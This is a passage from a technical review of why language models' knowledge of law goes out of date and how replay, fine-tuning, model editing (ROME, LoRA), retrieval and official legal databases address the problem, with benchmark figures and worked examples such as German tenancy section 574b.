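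The frozen modules may well preserve the old law, but the program can't reliably select it because it chooses modules by similarity of text. A question about an email from February 2024 is almost identical to one about an email from February 2025, so both questions would get nearly the same mixture of modules and, most likely, the same answer. *TiMoE* (2025) chooses by date instead. It combines separate models, each trained on a two-year slice of text, and excludes any whose slice ends after the date of the question. This stops later law from affecting the answer, but it discards up to two years of text from before that date and every later judgment that explains how the old rule worked.

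As Prior and colleagues point out, *ChronosLex* and *LexTempus* both adapt only after new law has appeared in the training text.

### Replay can bring the old rule back

One example in *LexTempus* suggests that replay can lead a model to rely on outdated precedent. In *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights abandoned its earlier view that states could refuse legal recognition to transgender people. T.Y.S.S and Vuong had two models write reasoning for a later case, *L. v. Lithuania*. The modular system relied on *Goodwin*, but the model trained with replay upheld the refusal by citing *Cossey v. the United Kingdom*, a 1990 decision that *Goodwin* had displaced. They blame replay for mixing old and new cases without regard to their order.

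This is one pair of generated passages, and the paper's second example is less convincing. The paper criticizes the replay model for citing a 2015 judgment on political speech instead of a stricter 2020 decision, although the 2015 judgment is still good law. In both examples, the preferred citation is also the newer one, so neither shows whether the modular system would cite *Cossey* correctly for a dispute from 1995.

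Research on replay has since moved to much larger models. In *Replay on Demand* (2026), Thede, Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, continued the pretraining of models with 4 to 35 billion weights on legal or German text. They scored old and new passages and filled each batch with the highest-scoring ones, so the share of old data was not fixed in advance. An old passage's score is its current loss minus its loss before the update began, which measures how much the model has forgotten. A new passage's score is its current loss minus the loss of a separate model that has already trained on the new text without replay, which measures how much remains to be learned. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so most of the selected text is new, and the share of old text grows as the model begins to forget.

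On legal text, a 12-billion-weight model from Nvidia learned as much with this method as with a fixed 10 percent of replay, but forgot less. Its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning dropped by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The method also helped with Qwen3.5, whose original training data isn't public, with Nvidia's data as a stand-in. This matters to a legal publisher that wants to update someone else's open model, though the publisher has to pay for the extra scoring and the separate reference model.

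Thede and colleagues measured how well the models predicted legal text, but did not test whether the models had learned any changed rule. Their score may even hinder such learning. Suppose the old data contains pages saying that the tenant's objection needs written form. Once the model has learned to expect "text form", its loss on those pages rises. The method then counts the change as forgetting and trains the model on the old pages again. The effect may be small for an obscure provision, since general replay data probably contains few pages about any one section, but it could be larger for a famous rule that thousands of pages repeat. Removing superseded statements from the replay data, or labelling them with dates, should reduce the problem.

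### How much law goes out of date

An earlier Thai test set, NitiBench, gives a rough idea of how fast a model's legal knowledge ages. Over two years, 2.3 percent of its citations went out of date, which is about 1.2 percent a year. Eighteen months after the end of a model's knowledge, the expected share of stale provisions is

1 − (1 − 0.023)^0.75 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percent.

Many legal answers need more than one provision. If an answer needs five and they change independently of one another, the chance that at least one is stale is

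1 − (1 − 0.017)^5 ≈ 0.08, or 8 percent.

Legislatures tend to amend related sections in the same Act, so provisions often don't change independently. If all five provisions always changed together, the figure would fall to 1.7 percent. Some amendments are also editorial and don't change the right answer. For both reasons, 8 percent is probably too high for questions spread evenly over the law.

Users don't ask about all provisions equally often, though. People ask about a rule when it has just changed and they have read about it in the news or received a letter that mentions it. Legislatures also tend to amend the areas that cause the most disputes, such as tenancy, employment and tax, and lawyers have less reason to look up a section that has been unchanged for thirty years. If users were five times as likely to ask about a changed provision as about an unchanged one, the main provision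 in a question would be stale 8 percent of the time instead of 1.7 percent. If the other four provisions in the answer change at the ordinary rate, about 14 percent of answers would rely on at least one stale provision.

The factor of five is a guess, and the Thai rate may not hold elsewhere. The estimate also assumes that the model's legal knowledge was perfect up to its cutoff, which the evidence on effective cutoffs contradicts. The true figure for ordinary users is probably above 8 percent, but it would be wrong to quote 8 percent as a measured error rate.

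### Do frequent releases solve the problem?

Developers now release new models often, but these releases cannot fully replace continual updating because some contain no newer training data. According to the dates that Pęzik and colleagues compiled, Meta gave the same cutoff, December 2023, for its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, and for Llama 3.3, released that December. A developer can improve a model by changing its fine-tuning without teaching it any newer law.

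The argument also depends on a short gap between cutoff and release. The table shows this gap for seven models from 2024 and 2025, and the last sudden drop in each model's knowledge of the news.

| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Last drop | Months from stated cutoff to release | Months from last drop to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | November 2024 | December 2024 | 3 | 2 |
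| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | December 2024 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | June 2024 | June 2024 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | August 2024 | March 2024 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | December 2023 | September 2023 | 12 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | July 2024 | September 2023 | 13 | 23 |

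Newer models have since replaced all seven, and developers may have shortened the gap. They can't easily close it, because fine-tuning and safety testing come after the next-word training. If the gap is *L* months, and if the developer releases a model with newer data every *R* months and everyone switches to it immediately, the age of the model's knowledge runs from *L* to *L* + *R* and averages *L* + *R*/2. With a six-month gap, the average age is 12 months for yearly releases, 9 for half-yearly releases and 6.5 for monthly releases. At the Thai rate, again assuming that provisions change independently, about 6, 4 and 3 percent of five-provision answers, respectively, would contain a stale provision. More frequent releases help, but with diminishing returns, because even daily releases would leave the six-month gap.

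Those averages are also accurate only if every source is equally current at the cutoff. When old copies of a source outnumber newer ones, as they did with Wikipedia in the RedPajama data, a new model can still reflect an old version of a particular statute. Some users also delay switching to a new model. A law firm that has spent months checking a product built on one model has good reason to keep using that model, as does a company whose software depends on how it behaves.

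Even a model with no gap between its training cutoff and the present would solve only part of the problem. In the week an amendment takes effect, courts and commentators haven't yet written much about it, so pages on the old law still outnumber pages on the new. Newer training data also doesn't eliminate newer-law bias, which still affected the newest models that Huang and colleagues tested.

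## Fine-tuning and editing a model to change one law

Retraining runs a huge amount of text through a model, most of it unrelated to the rule that changed. A legal publisher correcting only the form of the tenant's objection in section 574b can instead start from a finished model and try to change that one rule. It can fine-tune the model on examples of the new rule or edit selected weights directly. Either method takes minutes or hours on a few processors. But users rarely ask about a rule in the form the publisher used to teach it.

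### How each method changes the weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Each training example is a request and a reply, and the program computes the loss only on the reply. *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024), a study of ways to update a model's knowledge of Chinese law, used requests to recite a particular article, with the article's new text as the reply. For section 574b, the reply would be the whole section with "text form" in place of "written form". This example would not mention email or the date the rule changed.

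Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model holds its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. If *W* is a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *α* is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only *A* and *B*. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains 16.8 million weights, but with *r* = 32 the addition has only 262,144. This saves memory and time. It also limits how far the training can move the model, for good and ill.

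Model editing is meant to make a narrower change. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an edit that changes a model's answer to who the British prime minister is. The edit should also change the answer to who is married to the prime minister, but not the answer to when Rishi Sunak was born. Researchers use "locality" to mean leaving unrelated knowledge unchanged. An edit for section 574b should change the model's advice on an emailed objection but not its answers about section 568, because a landlord's notice of termination still needed written form in 2025.

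Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, treats one matrix inside the model as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key *k* is the list of numbers that reaches the matrix when the model reads the subject, here "section 574b of the Civil Code". The value is the list that comes out and influences the words that follow. The program first computes the key. It then searches for a new value *v*\* that makes the model produce the new statement, and finally changes the matrix:

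*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

*C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by *k* gives *W*′*k* = *v*\*, so the old key now gives the new value. The value for any other key *j* changes by the same vector, multiplied by *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*j* / *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*. This factor is small for an unrelated subject and may be large for a similar one, such as section 574a.

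ROME edits facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, where the object is normally a name or other short phrase. Wang and colleagues point out that the new object averages under seven characters in a standard test of such edits, while an article of China's Criminal Law averages 136 Chinese characters. They used the article's name as the subject, "content is" as the relation and the full article as the object, so a single value had to make the model produce the whole text. Later methods such as *AnyEdit* (2025) are meant for longer passages, so ROME's results on statutes may not apply to them.

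Training examples can be questions and answers about a law, not just recitations of it. In a method called Self-Edit, the model writes several questions about the new article and answers them with the article in view. The method then fine-tunes the model on the article together with these questions and answers. *AUTOLAW* (2025), a system for checking legal compliance, leaves the statute out of the edit and uses only a scenario and the expected answer.

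### LeKUBE's 180 invented amendments

To compare these methods, Wang and colleagues hired annotators from law schools to amend 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. The amendments are fictional but had to be legally plausible. Each changed the conduct that an article covers, the conditions for applying it or its legal consequences. For each article, the annotators also wrote one multiple-choice question about a legal scenario or an invented case. The amendment changes the correct answer to the question. A second annotator checked every item.

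The benchmark measures five things:

- **Accuracy** is whether the model can recite the new text when given the article's number, and name the article when given the text.
- **Generality** is whether it can answer true-or-false questions about what changed, and the case questions.
- **Locality** is whether it still recites, names and describes 60 articles that nobody amended.
- **Scalability** is whether learning all 180 amendments together works as well as learning one chapter at a time, with a separate copy of the model for each of nine chapters.
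- **Retainability** is whether the early chapters survive when the same model learns the later ones.

The researchers tested four Chinese models from 2023 and 2024, with 6 to 13 billion weights. They first trained the two general-purpose models on the existing national law, so that all four would have old rules to replace. They compared nine conditions. One left the model unchanged, and another supplied the correct article with each question. Two used retrieval, one with BM25, a standard word-matching search, and the other with Lawformer, a model that compares the meaning of legal texts. The other five changed the weights, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, Self-Edit, ROME or Knowledge Neurons, which looks for the individual units that store a fact and edits them.

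The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models, Baichuan2 first and LegalAID, a legal model, second.

| Condition | Recites new text | Names the article | Knows what changed | Case questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1 / 1 | 51 / 47 | 55 / 62 | 42 / 37 |
| Correct article supplied | 32 / 51 | 99 / 74 | 67 / 62 | 64 / 44 |
| Retrieval, BM25 | 7 / 17 | 87 / 67 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 35 |
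| Retrieval, Lawformer | 1 / <1 | 90 / 69 | 51 / 53 | 43 / 32 |
| Full fine-tuning | 77 / 94 | 41 / 52 | 58 / 62 | 44 / 40 |
| LoRA | 1 / 2 | 47 / 47 | 55 / 62 | 42 / 35 |
| Self-Edit | 100 / 70 | <1 / 52 | 56 / 62 | 47 / 38 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 1 / 1 | 51 / 46 | 55 / 62 | 42 / 37 |
| ROME | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

### Reciting a rule and applying it

Full fine-tuning raised LegalAID's score on reciting the new articles from 1 to 94 percent, but its score on the case questions rose only from 37 to 40 percent. That increase is five more correct answers out of 180, which could easily be chance. A publisher that checked its update only by asking for the text of each article would conclude that the update had worked almost perfectly.

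Baichuan2 is a clearer example than LegalAID. LegalAID scored only 44 percent on the case questions even when given the correct article, so most of its errors had little to do with whether it knew the new law. Baichuan2 scored 64 percent with the article supplied, so it could apply many of the new rules. After fine-tuning, it could recite 77 percent of the new rules but still scored only 44 percent on the cases, two points above the model with no update.

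As with the German questions on later amendments, a model that correctly applied the old rule would get the case questions wrong. The 42 percent of correct answers without an update must therefore come from guesses and mistakes, and small gains over that score mean little.

The form of the training examples probably explains much of the gap. Fine-tuning taught the model to produce an article's text when a request names the article. A case question describes what someone did without naming the article, so it may not trigger what the model learned. Fine-tuning did not help much even with the reverse task, in which the model is given the new text and asked which article it is. LegalAID rose from 47 to 52 percent on this task, while Baichuan2 fell from 51 to 41 percent.

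Self-Edit should help here, because its examples include questions. With Self-Edit, Baichuan2 scored 47 percent on the cases, the best result of any method that changed its weights, and recited all 180 articles without an error. But its score on naming articles fell from 51 percent to under 1 percent. Only 2 percent of its replies to that task named any article, right or wrong, so the training had damaged its ability to do what the question asked. LegalAID was not damaged in this way, and its score on naming articles rose to 52 percent.

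Supplying the article had the opposite effect, with Baichuan2 reproducing it perfectly only 32 percent of the time but doing far better on the cases than after any change to its weights. Perfect recitation is neither necessary nor sufficient for applying a rule. Ordinary retrieval helped much less, at 45 percent with BM25. The search had to find the right version in a collection of 110,750 documents that contained both the old and new ones.

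### What the updates damaged

ROME did worst. Three of the four models gave no correct answer to any case question or true-or-false question after the edits, even though guessing would get about half of the true-or-false questions right. The number of edits seems to be the main cause. When Wang and colleagues edited a fresh copy of Baichuan2 for each chapter, with an average of 20 amendments, it scored 36 percent on the case questions, compared with zero when they made all 180 edits in one copy. LegalAID fell from 30 percent to zero in the same comparison. LegalAID also answered 28 percent of the criminal-law questions correctly after the criminal-law edits, but none after the Civil Code edits that followed. This matters because a single Act can amend many statutes at once, as Germany's 2024 bureaucracy relief law does.

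Full fine-tuning can fail in this way too. ChatLaw, another of the legal models, answered 27 percent of the case questions when fine-tuned on one chapter at a time and none when fine-tuned on all nine together. But Baichuan2 and LegalAID kept their scores on the criminal-law questions when fine-tuning moved on to the Civil Code.

Retrieval did best on locality, as expected, since it changes no weights. Knowledge Neurons did best among the methods that change weights, but its scores on the amended articles were almost the same as with no update, and a method that changes so little would preserve most other knowledge anyway. The locality measure is also crude, because it adds a point when a model does at least as well as before on a task and subtracts one when it does worse, however large the drop.

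LoRA's failure is harder to judge. It trained only 0.12 percent as many weights as ChatGLM3 contains, and the models barely learned the new texts. The researchers used the same learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step) as for full fine-tuning, although LoRA often needs a higher one. The failure may therefore be due more to this setting than to LoRA, which has stored new facts successfully in other experiments.

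Editing wasn't faster either. Updating Baichuan2 took 15 minutes with LoRA and 30 with full fine-tuning on two processors. ROME took 57 minutes on four processors. Self-Edit took almost three hours, because the model first had to generate the training material and there was much more of it to train on.

*LeKUBE* can't show whether an updated model would still apply the old version of an article to facts that predate the change. Its examples present the new text as the article's content, with no start date, and its case questions have only the answer under the new text. A model could therefore score perfectly and still have a severe bias toward newer law.

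### Commercial fine-tuning services

Customers can't change the weights of a closed model themselves, so some developers offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples and gets access to a private, adapted copy. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested these services on three OpenAI models and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, using the default settings except for the number of passes through the data.

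After up to 30 training passes, the OpenAI models could answer 91 to 100 percent of the questions about new facts when the wording matched their training data exactly. When the researchers rephrased questions about recent news, GPT-4o mini still got 98 percent right, but GPT-4o got only 56 percent. On rephrased questions about invented people, which covered facts such as a person's weight or occupation, the three models averaged 48 percent. The Gemini models got at most 6 percent right, even with the original wording.

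Replacing an existing fact was harder. The OpenAI models averaged 40 percent on short patient cases involving changed medical guidelines, and 10 percent when they had to write code using the new names of renamed functions in a programming library. Wu and colleagues suggest that an update has to displace what the model already knows and carry the change everywhere the fact matters. Guessing also helps more on the patient cases, some of which need only a yes or no, than on the coding test, where a model is unlikely to guess a new function name.

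One patient case closely resembles a question about an amended statute. The guideline had raised the age for routinely vaccinating healthy adults against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o correctly answered "75 years" when asked for the threshold. But it recommended the vaccine for a healthy 72-year-old woman because she was over 60.

The researchers also changed the dates in questions. After teaching the models that the temperature at the start of a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, they moved the date years into the future, and the models still answered 103 degrees. The right response to all such questions was to decline, which the OpenAI models did 4 to 10 percent of the time. A model that learned "text form" from undated examples would probably give the same answer for an email from February 2024. The news examples never showed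 the models that a different date could require a different answer, so these failures may come more from the training set than from fine-tuning itself.

All five models date from 2024, and the services may have improved since. The developers disclosed little about their methods, so it is hard to know why the Google service did so much worse.

### Does fine-tuning teach style but not facts?

People often say that fine-tuning can teach a model how to write but not what is true. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, first reproduced this contrast. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro with LoRA to answer in one of ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic or melancholic, and another model matched the answers to the right tones 96.3 percent of the time. They then fine-tuned it on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events that happened after its training cutoff, and it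 answered only 11 percent of questions about those events correctly.

But the two tasks differ in more than whether they teach style or facts. The model had only one tone to learn, and it learned that tone from conversations and then used it in conversations. The articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, in a format very different from the exam questions. Zhao and colleagues therefore varied these features separately. They trained nearly 700 models on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts and gave each model six kinds of test. They kept only test questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when it was shown the facts.

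Question-and-answer pairs were among the best training material for nearly every kind of test, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the worst. The pairs even prepared the model better than articles did for filling gaps in an article. Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, even though the researchers increased the training data in proportion. Whether the facts concerned the real world or a character the model should play made no clear difference. A model can learn a few facts well from suitable examples, so the saying is wrong as a general rule.

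A single legal amendment is a small amount to learn, and the models learned changes of category fairly easily. Replacing "written form" with "text form" is a change of this kind. The models had more trouble with numbers, usually producing a figure of about the right size but often the wrong one, such as 912 donors instead of 578. A model could get a cap on damages or a qualifying period for unfair dismissal wrong in the same way, and a reader would find the error hard to spot because the figure is plausible.

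The models were also generally poor at using a learned fact as one step in a longer argument, even when they could state it when asked directly. Training on worked examples of such reasoning improved answers to reasoning questions but made answers to direct questions worse. Most legal questions from clients require this kind of reasoning, from the facts of a case to a rule and then to a result. The saying is therefore a poor description of what fine-tuning can store, but it is still a fair warning to anyone who wants legal advice from a fine-tuned model.

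The training sets were also large, at about 10,000 characters per fact. The amendment to section 574b is a single line, so someone would have to write or generate several pages of questions and answers about it.

### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Two studies have compared training and retrieval as ways to give models knowledge of events after their training cutoffs. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues took Wikipedia text about US events from August to November 2023 and had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions about it. They trained three small models on the raw text by next-word prediction, a small-scale form of continual pretraining. In a second version, they added ten paraphrases of each passage.

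Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used more than 10,000 questions about events of 2024, each meant to require several pieces of information. They tested next-word training, retrieval, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the models trained on questions with the correct answers marked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would be expected to score 25 percent.

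| Study and model | No update | Next-word training | With ten paraphrases | Trained on questions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia, Mistral 7B | 48 | 50 | 59 | – | 88 |
| Ovadia, Llama 2 7B | 35 | 22 | 39 | – | 59 |
| Ovadia, Orca 2 7B | 46 | 51 | 57 | – | 88 |
| Yang, Mistral 7B | 28 | 32 | – | 81 | 65 |
| Yang, Llama 2 7B | 28 | 33 | – | 83 | 67 |
| Yang, Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 33 | 39 | – | 88 | 75 |

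Both studies found that training on the raw text helped little, and in the first it made Llama 2 worse. Paraphrases helped all three models that received them, and accuracy kept rising as Ovadia and colleagues added more. A model may only memorise a sentence if it sees one wording, while several wordings make it more likely to connect the fact with different questions. Even with ten paraphrases, the models scored 19 to 31 points below retrieval. The comparison somewhat favours retrieval, because each question came from a single passage in the collection and the search only had to find that passage.

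Training on questions beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points in Yang's results, which seems to reverse the order. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same short passages, so the two sets could easily cover the same facts. The fine-tuned models also had an output layer that only chooses among four options, so they could learn what a correct option tends to look like, and they couldn't explain their choices. The supervised models improved about as much on an older set of school science questions, which suggests that practice with the format contributed a good deal to the gains.

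The result still has some value for a publisher, which can write practice questions about every amendment it cares about. It doesn't show that the model would do equally well on an amendment that had no practice questions.

In Ovadia's experiments, combining retrieval with fine-tuning on the same material worked worse than retrieval alone. Mistral's score fell from 88 to 81 percent, and Llama 2's fell from 59 to 33 percent. With paraphrases in the training material, the scores fell less, to 83 and 52 percent. Training a model on new law could therefore make it less able to use the statute that a search supplies.

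### New facts and false answers about old ones

Fine-tuning can also introduce errors about rules that nobody meant to change. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier research found that models tend to state more falsehoods as the share of new facts in their fine-tuning data grows. Words from the new answers also become more probable in contexts where they don't belong. After an update to section 574b, a model might start giving "text form" as the required form for other declarations, including a landlord's notice of termination.

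In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these first rose to 93 percent as the model got used to the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed high, which shows that the errors came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

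They also found that teaching the model that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. Replacing the invented names with random codes almost eliminated this damage, even with a million new facts. Interference therefore seems to depend on how similar the new subject is to subjects the model has already learned. This is a concern for statutes, because neighbouring sections have almost identical names and cover closely related matters. But with lifelike names the damage grew with the number of new facts, and a publisher teaching one amendment adds far fewer than 8,000.

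The proposed remedy, self-distillation, adds a penalty whenever the model's word probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. With it, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. However, these were facts the model didn't know, whereas an amendment contradicts something it does know. Suppose the earlier copy gives "text" a probability of 2 percent and "written" 98 percent. If the ordinary loss and the penalty have equal weight and *q* is the new probability of "text", training minimises

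−log *q* − 0.02 log *q* − 0.98 log (1 − *q*),

apart from a constant. The minimum is at *q* = 1.02/2, or 51 percent. Kaplan and colleagues also sharpened the probabilities before comparing them, which would raise the figure to about 63 percent. The new rule still wins, but only just, and a question in an unfamiliar form could tip the model back to the old one. A publisher could avoid this by applying the penalty only to examples about rules that have not changed.

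### The best case for fine-tuning

The strongest result for teaching facts comes from a method that prepares the model before it sees the new text. In *SELF-TUNING*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 7B on one set of documents together with exercises about them, such as writing a title, filling in a missing name or explaining the topic from memory. They then trained it on new documents as plain text, along with the earlier questions as review. The model answered 37 percent of questions about 127 new biographies correctly, compared with 6 percent after ordinary next-word training, and its scores on older knowledge did not fall. The unmodified model scored 55 percent when given the document, so the method closed more than half of the gap.

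The new documents needed no exercises of their own, which would suit a publisher that receives a new statute every week. But the biographies were single paragraphs about people not covered in the model's earlier training, so there was no old version to unlearn.

Together, the experiments suggest that a good training set for section 574b would restate the rule in many wordings and consist mostly of questions and answers, including cases in which someone sends an email and the model has to reach a result. Some questions would give the section number and ask for the rule, and others would give the rule and ask for the section number. About half of the cases would be set before 1 January 2025 and have the old answer, so that the model has to use the date. Questions about section 568 and other neighbouring rules would help keep the model from wrongly applying "text form" to them. None of these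 studies tested this full combination on a real amendment, so how well it would work is unknown.

Fine-tuning may be more useful for teaching a model a procedure than a legal rule. A publisher could train a model to identify and date the decisive event, then search for the version of the law in effect on that day before answering. In the Chinese tests, a reminder to consider timing more than tripled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on cases under the old law, which suggests that training could help too. Like a tone, the procedure is one thing to learn and applies to every question. It also stays current when parliament amends another section, whereas a model trained on the text of section 574b needs new training each time that text changes.

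## Official legal databases as a source of current law

A model that looks up the version of section 574b in force on the date of an email can answer correctly only if some collection holds that version and its dates. Governments now publish most of their law online, where retrieval systems can search it. These official databases differ in how quickly they add changes to the law and in whether a court would accept their text.

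### Which text has legal authority

The authentic text of a law is the version with legal effect, usually the one published in an official gazette. In the EU, only the electronic edition of the Official Journal has had this status since July 2013, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Many authentic texts are amending Acts, which are hard to use on their own. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 1,031 Acts of the Thai parliament since 2002, of which 567 amend or repeal earlier ones.

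A consolidated text is easier to read but usually has less authority. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's consolidated texts have no legal effect and serve only as documentation. The same is true of private editors' versions, according to EU Monitor's *Codification of Legislation*. A consolidated text becomes law only if the EU adopts it as a new act, a process called codification.

The United States Code arranges the general and permanent federal statutes into 54 titles, and the authority of its consolidated text varies by title. Congress has enacted some titles as law, and their text is legal evidence of the law. The text of the other titles is prima facie evidence, which a court accepts unless someone shows that the original Acts differ. This rule applies to the printed edition, but the website uses the same database, according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *About the United States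 Code and This Website*.

Federal agencies publish their regulations in the Federal Register, a daily gazette, and the Code of Federal Regulations arranges them by subject. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains in its online copy of the Code that courts must take notice of the Federal Register, while the Code is prima facie evidence of the original text. The eCFR, an electronic version of the Code that editors update daily, has less authority than either. The eCFR page *What is the legal status of this publication?* describes it as an informational resource that legal researchers should check against the official publications. According to *Electronic Code of Federal Regulations*, an entry in the government's data catalogue, only the PDF and text files of the annual edition have legal status.

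The US Government Publishing Office's *Developer Hub* offers both the annual edition of the Code of Federal Regulations and the eCFR for download. A developer who chooses the annual edition for its better legal status may get an older rule. For most questions, it seems better to answer from the newer consolidated text and link to the authentic act it is based on.

Legislation.gov.uk is the official place of publication for new UK legislation, and editors also use it to publish "revised" versions that include later amendments, according to The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

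### How quickly amendments appear

The table compares the four databases. The EUR-Lex delay comes from *Consolidation of the European Union legislation and codification*, a Council note from about 2016, and the EUR-Lex access details come from the site's *Frequently asked questions* (2018). The delay and the access details may have changed since then.

| Database | When an amendment appears in the text | Past versions | Files and interfaces |
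|---|---|---|---|
| United States Code | varies, with more than three months for one large Act | every update since Public Law 113-21, and yearly versions since 1994 | XML and PDF files for each update |
| eCFR | about two business days after it takes effect | the text as posted on earlier days | XML files, and an interface that needs no key |
| legislation.gov.uk | within three months of taking effect, as a target | dated versions, for most Acts from February 1991 | XML interface |
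| EUR-Lex | mostly within a few weeks | every consolidated version, labelled by date | web service for registered users, and bulk files of the Official Journal since 2004 |

A delay causes errors only if the amendment takes effect before the editors have finished. The change to section 574b took effect 64 days after Germany's gazette printed it, so an editor who needed two months would still have been on time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU's Official Journal published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, on 24 July 2026. The regulation entered into force only three days later.

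Among other changes, the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed obligations for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke produced a marked-up text of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which it last updated on 30 July. If the official consolidated text took the usual few weeks to appear, a system that relied on it would have given companies the old start date in the meantime. Using the law firm's copy could have provided the new date, but that copy has no official standing.

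Date labels on EUR-Lex can also make a text look more complete than it is. The identifier of each consolidated version, such as 02009L0156-20161018, ends in the date when the latest amendment in that version became applicable. A program can look up the law for a given day by choosing the version with the latest date on or before that day. If the editors haven't yet consolidated a newer amendment, the program gets the previous version without any warning. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, found that the consolidated Machinery Regulation on EUR-Lex, dated 29 June 2023, lacked the latest amendments and corrections.

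On legislation.gov.uk, a box above each provision lists changes that the editors have not yet made to the text. But The National Archives typically takes four to eight weeks to add the effects of new legislation to these lists, so for a month or two a provision may show neither the change nor a warning. In August 2026, the banner over the *Perjury Act 1911* stated only that the text included "all changes known to be in force", and noted that other changes might start later.

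An amendment that is not yet in force can produce a "prospective version" with no start date, according to *Legislation.gov.uk data reuse documentation*. A program must not interpret the missing date as meaning that the version has always applied. The same documentation describes amendments that change the meaning or scope of a provision without changing its words. A system that takes only the text of the provision will miss these amendments even when the editors are up to date. The site may also lack past versions of regulations made before 2018 that the government has entirely revoked.

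The eCFR has the shortest delay of the four, but its dates can mislead too. Before an amendment takes effect, the editors add a link to it, and the agency can still correct, delay or withdraw it. But when part of a new regulation takes effect later than the text around it, the eCFR includes that part immediately, with a note giving its effective date. A program that drops the notes will present a future rule as current law. Temporary rules that last less than a year never appear. If a federal court strikes down part of a rule and the agency republishes it, the new wording gets the same amendment date as the original, so the date won't show when the text changed.

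### One Act's path into the United States Code

The United States Code can carry a recent official date and still lack an important law. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, part of the House of Representatives, maintains the Code with a team of 17, including seven attorneys who work on updates, according to FDLP Academy's *An Inside Look at the United States Code* (2025). The office calls each update a release point and names it after the newest law it covers. If a large Act takes longer to add, the office publishes the update without it and notes the omission.

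GPO's *House Calendars, Final* records that Public Law 119-21, the budget reconciliation Act of 2025, became law on 4 July 2025. The table tracks the Act through the next four updates in the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Prior Release Points*.

| Newest law covered | Date of that law | Includes the Act of 4 July? |
|---|---|---|
| 119-23 | 7 July 2025 | no |
| 119-26 | 16 July 2025 | no |
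| 119-27 | 18 July 2025 | no |
| 119-31 | 30 July 2025 | yes |

The office can't have published the last update before 30 July, so the Act was missing for at least 26 days. Suppose a developer downloaded the 18 July update, and on 25 July a user asked about a section that the Act had changed with immediate effect. The system would give the old rule from an official text that appeared to be current as of two weeks after the Act.

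The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's website displays a currency date above each section of the United States Code and, if newer laws affect the section, a list of "Pending Updates" with a link to the details, according to the office's *Currency and Updating*. The office also publishes *United States Code Classification Tables*, which list the sections amended by recent laws. A program could check these tables before answering, but one that stores only the text of each section has no warning that the text may be out of date.

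Some Acts take much longer to appear. Public Law 117-328, from around New Year 2023, was missing from the update of 20 March 2023 and first appears in an update named for a law of 10 April. An update's name and date may not identify its contents. Two updates are named for Public Law 119-73 of 23 January 2026, but only one includes Public Law 119-60. A developer therefore has to record which laws an update excludes as well as its date.

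### Past versions in Germany

Germany's main weakness is that it has no public, machine-readable database of past consolidated texts with legal authority, so Prior and colleagues relied on the private site buzer.de. A system assessing an email from February 2024 must also rely on a private archive or reconstruct the rule in force at that time from the gazette.

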